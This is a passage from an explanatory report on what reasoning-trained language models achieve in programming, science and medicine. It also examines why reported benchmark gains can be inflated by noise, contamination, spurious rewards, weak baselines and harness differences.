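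A year later, models were solving problems of this kind. In July 2026 an OpenAI system entered the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, whose algorithm problems are known for requiring a lot of thought and relatively little code. It solved all five, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The system had no internet access and combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). One problem took it about three hours and several failed attempts. OpenAI sponsored the event, and five problems are a small sample, but the result makes it hard to argue that reasoning models can only recombine familiar techniques.

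### Training on real code changes

Contest programs are short and self-contained, whereas most professional programming involves changing large existing codebases. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 real bug reports and requests from GitHub, although later audits found serious faults in its grading. OpenAI's researchers report that o1-preview scored 8.1 points above GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points above o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points above o1. They present this as evidence that reasoning helps beyond contests. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how much o3 was trained on similar tasks, so the gain could also come from that training.

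Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) describe a public method for such practice in *SWE-RL*. They collected about 11 million pull requests (proposed code changes on GitHub) and selected those that fixed a reported bug. They left out every project that appears in SWE-bench. In training, the model gets the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, including some that need no change. It reasons about the problem and then writes its edits. A response in the wrong format receives a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward ranges from 0 to 1 according to how closely the text of the edit resembles the developer's own.

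This partial credit matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts with equal rewards. When Wei and colleagues gave credit only for an exact match, the average reward grew more slowly and was still about zero at the end of training. But text similarity is a crude measure of correctness. A working fix that uses a different approach gets a low reward, and a near-copy with one wrong operator gets almost the full reward. The researchers acknowledge that the reward may discourage alternative solutions.

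SWE-RL trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned Meta model, for 1,600 steps. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but only with a harness that generated 500 candidate fixes per issue and used tests to choose one. It solved 33.6% with 20 candidates. To isolate the effect of training, SWE-RL also gave each model the files that needed changing and let it write a single fix.

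| Model | Correct format (%) | Issues fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| Same model, SWE-RL | 95.6 | 34.8 |

Much of the SWE-RL model's apparent gain over the original model came from formatting its edits correctly. When the original model's edits were correctly formatted, they fixed the issue about 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the SWE-RL model, though the original may have managed the format mainly on easier issues. Supervised fine-tuning on data built from the same pull requests is a fairer baseline, and reinforcement learning beat it by 5.2 percentage points, or 26 issues.

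Wei and colleagues also report that training only on bug fixes improved general reasoning. The score on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the original model scored 70.9% when graders also accepted answers in another common format, which leaves a gain of under 3 points. The improvement in predicting a program's output, from 61.9% to 75.5%, is more convincing, although the model trained with supervised fine-tuning reached 75.1%. Scores on a test of using software libraries did not change. The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning is that it made the model no worse elsewhere, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered several scores.

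The main alternative to rewarding text similarity is to apply the model's edit, run the project's tests and reward the model if they pass. This accepts any fix that works and rejects an edit that closely resembles the correct fix but doesn't work, though incomplete tests can still reward a wrong fix. It also requires a working copy of each project, with all its dependencies, and enough computing power to run the tests many thousands of times. Wei and colleagues chose text similarity to avoid these requirements, and they name running the code as a next step. They did not train a test-based version for comparison, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using text similarity instead.

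### From code to finished software

A large project from 2026 gives some idea of what current systems can finish. Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the original had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. About 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel, took 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. At public prices, the computation would have cost about $165,000.

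Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account isn't independent, and the year of human work is his estimate. The port is in use, however. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had run on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own installation. A port is also a favourable task, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Nobody attempted the port with a comparable model that lacked reasoning training, so that training's contribution is unknown.

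Across the software industry, AI tools have increased coding activity more than software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers over time. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, and the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases rose by only about 30%. The generations of tools differ in their models, interfaces and autonomy, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training either.

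Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the human work that remains, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI to human work would rise by only about 2.5%. For illustration, in a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weight on both kinds of effort, unlimited AI effort would raise output by at most 26% if human effort stayed fixed. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large marketplaces but no rise in total usage. Usage is a demanding measure because it depends on how much time people have for apps as well as on how many apps developers can write.

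## How much did science and expert problem solving improve?

Contest mathematics and programming require little specialist knowledge. Science questions usually require some, so a model can fail because it lacks a fact or because it draws a wrong conclusion from facts it has. Longer reasoning should help more with wrong conclusions than with missing facts, and the scores by subject partly support this.

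### GPQA Diamond

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other specialists in the same fields answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors identified later. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

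Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. Because of this selection, the human scores above are a poor baseline. For the o1 announcement, OpenAI had people with doctorates answer the Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. With one attempt per question, GPT-4o averaged 50.6% and o1 averaged 77.3%. In a table that OpenAI published in September 2026, the score is about 96%, or about eight wrong answers, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

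Guessing inflates low scores the most. If a model can solve a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$. On that simple assumption, GPT-4o could solve 34% of the questions, o1 could solve 70%, and a model that scores 96% can solve 95%.

OpenAI's announcement also gives the scores by subject.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
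|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 64.7 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 69.2 |

Physics improved most, as one would expect if the improvement came mainly from multi-step derivation. The gain in biology was between one and two questions, which is too small to support any conclusion about that subject.

As on AIME, DeepSeek's results isolate the effect of reinforcement learning better than a comparison of GPT-4o with o1. When DeepSeek applied RLVR to a model already fine-tuned on rewritten traces, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose 4.6 points, from 66.1% to 70.7%. The same training step added 15 points on AIME, so in this case reinforcement learning improved scores much less on science questions than on contest mathematics.

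### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a harder test by rejecting questions that existing models could answer. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model on a panel got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if no more than one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers. The final 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors and cover more than a hundred subjects. About 14% require an image, and 24% are multiple choice.

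On the full set, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. On the text-only questions, GPT-4o scored 2.3%, o1 7.8%, DeepSeek-R1 8.5%, and o3-mini at high effort 13.4%. But the panel included GPT-4o and o1, so the filter removed questions that these two could answer. R1 and o3-mini were not on the panel, so a fairer baseline for them is xAI's chat model Grok 2, which was also not on the panel and scored 3.2% on the text-only questions.

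Scores with tools are not directly comparable to either set of figures, because a model can search for facts it doesn't know. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on the full set without tools and 45.8% with web search and code execution. Phan and colleagues removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, but a model can still combine several searches or calculate an answer with code.

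The text-only scores by subject, from early 2025, give more information about what kind of question gained.

| Subject | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | o3-mini, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3 | 7.4 | 18.6 |
| Physics | 1.5 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Biology and medicine | 5.0 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Chemistry | 2.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Humanities | 2.6 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

o3-mini is a small model that OpenAI aimed at science, mathematics and programming. It scored about twice as high as o1 or more in mathematics and physics, but lower in chemistry and the humanities. The filter can't explain this pattern, because it put o1 at a disadvantage in every subject. A likelier explanation is that o3-mini was better at derivation and knew fewer specialist facts. Even so, o1 improved on GPT-4o in the humanities too, so the gains were not confined to subjects that depend on calculation. Phan and colleagues warn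 against reading much into small differences between scores this close to zero.

High scores on this test will also be hard to interpret. In an audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers, and a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. Some of those answers may be right, since reviewers occasionally missed an old paper that settled the question. But a model that scores well above 85% may be matching some answers that experts would dispute.

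### Reinforcement learning in chemistry

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam show that models improved at science questions, but they don't show what happens when developers train a model directly on a science. FutureHouse, a research laboratory in San Francisco, trained a model on chemistry. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025) describes this model, ether0, which was built from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model with 24 billion parameters.

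The dataset contains 640,730 problems of 18 types. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction written in SMILES, which represents chemical structures as text (ethanol is CCO). In one type, the model must propose a molecule with a given formula and certain functional groups, the groups of atoms that determine how it reacts. In others, it must predict the product of a reaction, find a way to make a molecule from ingredients that can be bought, or modify a molecule to make it more soluble.

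A response earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and a correct answer, and usually 0 otherwise. For most problem types, a program could check the answer by fixed rules. For solubility and synthesis problems, the check relied on machine-learning models that predict chemical properties or reaction products, so those rewards are only as reliable as the models' predictions. ether0's answers to some open-ended problems contained undesirable chemical structures. The researchers removed such answers from the fine-tuning data and later added a reward for better molecules.

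Training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 14,021 shortened traces from DeepSeek-R1. They kept traces that ended in wrong answers, because R1 solved under 1% of the problems in many types.
2. They trained seven specialist models with GRPO, each on one type of problem or a group of related types.
3. They fine-tuned a single model on the first set of traces and 186,010 responses from the specialists.
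4. They trained that model with GRPO on all the problem types, using 384 GPUs for four days.

In up to 90% of the groups in a batch, every attempt earned the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal. The researchers therefore kept a store of problems that the model had recently solved in some attempts and failed to solve in others, and drew part of each batch from it.

ether0 beat the general-purpose models in the comparison, including o1, on every type of problem with an open answer. It also beat four human contractors, who could use drawing software but no databases or web search. On multiple-choice questions about properties such as toxicity and scent, it scored 50.1%, compared with 52.2% for o1. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that open problems suit reinforcement learning better because many have several correct answers, which leaves more to explore and less to memorise. They also had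 far fewer multiple-choice problems to train on.

The model needed relatively little new data. It predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples, while the Molecular Transformer, a specialised model, reached 64.1% with nearly 480,000. When the researchers retrained the specialised model on their own smaller set, it stayed below 30%. The comparison does not account for whatever chemistry the Mistral model had learned in pretraining, which probably explains part of its advantage.

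To test whether the reasoning traces helped, the researchers trained a second model on the same fine-tuning data with the reasoning removed. The reasoning model did better on most types of problem. The improvement was large for finding a molecule with a given formula or functional groups, where a model can count atoms and try again if they don't match. It was smaller for predicting reactions and translating chemical names. Reasoning had no clear benefit for editing a molecule to change its solubility or for completing a fragment. During training, the model came to check its work and backtrack more often, mainly on the problems where reasoning helped a lot.

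The researchers controlled the data, so this is better evidence than the exam scores that reasoning traces help when a solution has parts to build and check. But in specialising, ether0 lost its base model's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. The researchers also don't expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, and they did not train it to use tools.

### Diagnosis by doctors and models

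*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, reports six experiments that tested o1-preview and o1 on medical cases. In the experiment closest to practice, o1, GPT-4o and two experienced physicians read the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them, and they could rarely tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

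| Stage of care | o1 (%) | Physician 1 (%) | Physician 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Assessment by emergency physician | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was right in nine more cases than the better physician. By admission, when the records contained much more information, the difference was two cases.

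The other experiments used written cases, and their results varied widely. On five cases about managing a patient's treatment, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, it scored 97%, but its advantage over physicians and over GPT-4, which scored 92%, was not statistically significant. It also did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

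allenlimd's critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, attributes much of the 89% to the scoring. The marking scheme mostly awards points for each relevant item and deducts none for unnecessary tests, so a long list scores better than a short, well-judged one. For example, one question on investigating weight loss spreads 19 points over 22 items. The physicians' scores on these cases also came from an earlier study with different graders. The objection is weaker for the emergency experiment, where the same graders assessed everyone, although a longer list could still help there.

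In the study, o1-preview's first suggestion was correct in 66.3% of 101 published cases, and its first ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 81.2%. A list of ten can help a doctor who wants a second opinion, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to investigate.

The claims became more cautious between versions. The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, described "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The *Science* version drops the word "superhuman" and says that o1 did not always clearly improve on earlier models. Its abstract still says that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, which is too strong because some results were not significant.

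Outside experts mostly praised the design but questioned how far the results apply to patient care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the researchers did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. The data came from one hospital, and neither the model nor the physicians could examine a patient or look at a scan. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026).

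The study is good evidence that a reasoning model can suggest diagnoses from limited text at least as well as experienced doctors. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because it did not test the same model with and without its reasoning.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Exams and case reports have known answers, but in research, scientists must first find a question worth asking. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They selected 20 for closer study. An agent noticed that one of these genes was next to a series of short DNA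 repeats resembling those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

Anthropic named the CRISPR-like system ART and said its scientists had only given initial directions and done the lab work. The instructions asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Nobody yet knows what ART does or whether it can edit genes, and the preprint had not passed peer review. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

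Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing it. He first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

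Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, from October, reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it as part of a possible new system.

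Whether Mestre found the pattern first is a separate question from how capable Claude is. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude independently found what a specialist group already knew, which would still be a substantial result for 21 hours of searching. If Mestre's drafts were in the training data, the agents may have partly recalled the pattern. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts. Outsiders would need those, and a way to check the training data, to tell whether Claude discovered the pattern or recalled it.

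## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

A reported gain is the difference between two scores, so an error in either score changes the gain. On the tests that developers use most, ordinary measurement errors can be as large as the reported gains.

### Small tests and random seeds

A year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in sampling) can easily change one or two answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers can't exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points. The standard deviations in their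 main table are mostly between 3 and 6 points on AIME 2024. Even with these smaller deviations, two runs of the same model can easily differ by 5 points or more.

Averaging over many runs reduces the noise in a score. R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, scored 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of only $4.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.5$ points. But more runs can't correct for the contest's particular choice of 30 problems. If a new exam drew its problems at random from a large pool of similar ones, the model's long-run average on it would still have a standard deviation of just under 7 points. Part of this variation cancels in a comparison of two models on the same exam.

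Scores also depend on evaluation settings. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters with different hardware moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. A low limit on output length cuts off long reasoning traces before they reach an answer.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested many published models with the same software and hardware, tuning the sampling settings for each. The table shows a selection, with AIME scores averaged over ten runs and MATH-500 scores over three.

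| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation from R1 | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | Same model, then RLVR | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | Same model, then RLVR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretraining | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Same model, then RLVR | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models disappeared in this test. DeepScaleR was the only model built on R1-Distill-1.5B that improved robustly across benchmarks. Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained with their corrected version of GRPO, gained 15 points on MATH-500 but nothing on AIME 2025.

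The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning gave modest gains and that fine-tuning on reasoning traces generalised better. The first conclusion holds for these small public models, but it is weak evidence about R1-Zero or o1, which had far more training. The second fits what DeepSeek and the Qwen team found, that small models gain more from distillation than from direct reinforcement learning.

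### Base models that score too low

Testing the base model poorly inflates the apparent gain from training, as DeepSeek's prompt template did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this error in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official figure or with the scores of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported significantly lower scores for the untrained model, and in several cases the trained model scored below the untrained model when the latter was measured properly. The likely causes were an unsuitable prompt format, software that failed to recognise correct answers, a poor temperature setting or a low token limit.

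*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, reports a gain of 29.1 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from a starting score of about 49%. In the standardised test, the starting score was 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 14 points for the same final score.

That subtraction isn't quite fair, because a better test might also raise the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models. The Oat-Zero result partly avoids this problem because both its scores come from one setup. Its gain on MATH-500 was 15 points. Reinforcement learning improved this model on this test, but by about half as much as some papers suggest.

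### Memorised test problems

A further problem with MATH-500 is that some models may have memorized its questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the beginning of each problem and let them continue. One problem asked how many integers $n$ greater than 1 meet a condition, but the text was cut off before the condition was stated. Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition word for word, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Nobody could infer that condition from the opening. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued with a different question.

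The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AMC is another American school contest. Qwen's advantage vanishes on the two tests at the bottom, which appeared after Qwen2.5's release. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the problems, and its coherent solutions suggest that the data included worked solutions too. This overlap also offers another explanation for Oat-Zero's uneven gains, since its base model could reproduce a fifth of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025.

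A researcher who sees a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5 model can't tell whether training improved its reasoning or its recall. Some gains on these tests may still reflect better reasoning, because a model that can recite a problem may still work out the answer.

### Gains from random rewards

Scores can also rise when rewards carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. According to the first version of the paper, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised the score by 24.1 points. Random and incorrect rewards often produced no gain for Llama 3 or for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

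Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to the clipping rule in GRPO. Without clipping, these rewards should cancel out, because the advantages they produce average zero. Suppose the rule limits changes in a token's probability to 20% in either direction. If the probability rises above the upper limit, the algorithm ignores further rewards for that token but still applies penalties. It ignores penalties but still applies rewards if the probability falls below the lower limit. On average, clipping therefore pulls the probability back towards its old value.

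Wu and colleagues show why this tends to make random training strengthen tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$, which it can never reach, so only the upward pull can act on it. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and between them the random pushes roughly cancel.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that the starting model was more likely to choose, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, did not.

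Researchers disagree about which of Qwen's existing habits raises its score. Shao and colleagues point to "code reasoning", in which the model writes a solution as a Python program without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the frequency of code reasoning from 65% to over 90%, and Qwen's answers are more often correct when it reasons this way. Models without such a useful habit have less to gain from spurious rewards.

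Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B is mainly retrieving memorised answers. To test this, they generated RandomCalculation, a new set of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers caused its performance to collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, from January 2026, analyses the model's internal mechanisms and also argues that it relies on memorisation shortcuts.

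However, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Its problems are long sums with nothing to interpret, so a habit that helps with word problems might not help there. The two explanations also overlap, because Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of Qwen's solutions to truncated questions.

Part of the gain may be unrelated to either habit. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that changing the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. This fits Chandak and colleagues' complaint that much of the improvement comes from better use of the test format.

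Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the contamination explanations. They derive a bound on the clipping effect and argue that it is too weak to act as a learning signal. They argue that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, which by itself does not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, which contradicts the view that only Qwen-Math benefits. The Llama results are the more important counterexample, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and the experiments rely mainly on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* attributes such conflicting findings to differences in how well models already fit the task.

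Whoever is right, an improvement from true rewards isn't evidence that the model learned from correct answers if random rewards produce most of the same improvement. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends training a control model with random rewards and repeating every experiment on other model families.

### Access to the test and the software around the model

Commercial developers publish much less about their experiments, so disputes about their scores are harder to settle. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark on which no other model had passed 2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public at the same time. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, said in January 2025 that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and had access to the solutions for all but a holdout set of about 50. Many of the mathematicians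 who had written the problems did not know this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) gives several possible reasons for the lower score. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The model had also changed, and OpenAI said it had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

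These differences could explain the gap without any misuse of the problems. But nobody outside OpenAI ran the December version under the December conditions, so the 25% remains the company's own claim. Access to the problems also creates a risk even if a developer doesn't train on them, because the developer can use them to choose between versions of a model.

The same model can score very differently under different harnesses. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its test of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These features control what a model keeps from a long interaction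 as the record grows.

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Both numbers can be right. The common harness is fairer for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, but the higher score is more relevant to what a customer could achieve with Astra and OpenAI's own software. The 37-point difference can't be a gain from reinforcement learning, since the model was the same in both tests.

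Benchmark scores can be wrong because the tests are faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the 27.6% of the set that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower the score of a model that solves a problem properly, but exposure helps a model reproduce the particular fix that the tests expect, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect better recall.

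OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" that September. Harder successors such as SWE-bench Pro also grade fixes by running tests, so they need the same kind of audit before small score differences between models mean much.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried to avoid contamination and unreliable marking by using four puzzles. They could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move.

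| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $N$ actors and their agents without leaving an actor with a rival agent unprotected | Roughly proportional to $N$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

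"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model V3, using 25 attempts per puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On hard puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at a slightly higher difficulty.

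Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. With thinking on, Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the web. They conclude that reasoning models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

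Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus largely wrote, made two main objections. First, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. Second, Tower of Hanoi needs about ten tokens per move, so a model with a 64,000-token limit can't write out the solution for more than 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. However, he ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model can recall.

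The objection about River Crossing was right, and the revised Apple paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It also drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain most of the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, where a solution takes 127 or 255 moves. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end, for instance around move 40 or 50 of 255.

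Small errors that add up could also produce an early first mistake. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 127 moves in 28% of attempts, 255 moves in 8% and 511 moves in 0.6%. Half of its first mistakes would come by move 69. Accuracy would seem to collapse over two or three puzzle sizes, even though the model's skill at each move had not changed. The researchers tested for a related effect by removing random sampling from DeepSeek-R1, which still failed at about the same sizes. That doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because a model can still make mistakes without random sampling. But accumulating errors can't explain River Crossing, where Claude typically failed by the fourth move.

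Later replications gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that a reasoning model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they let it work in stages. It solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when they tested only solvable versions. But any number of pairs is easy with a four-seat boat, because one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time.

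Meyerson and colleagues went much further with a harness in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They supplied a small chat model with the strategy for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi and chose each move by a vote among several separate calls to the model. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. So the collapse shows a weakness in carrying out long procedures within a single response, but it is poor evidence of a limit on what a system built from language models can solve.

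### What a trustworthy comparison must report

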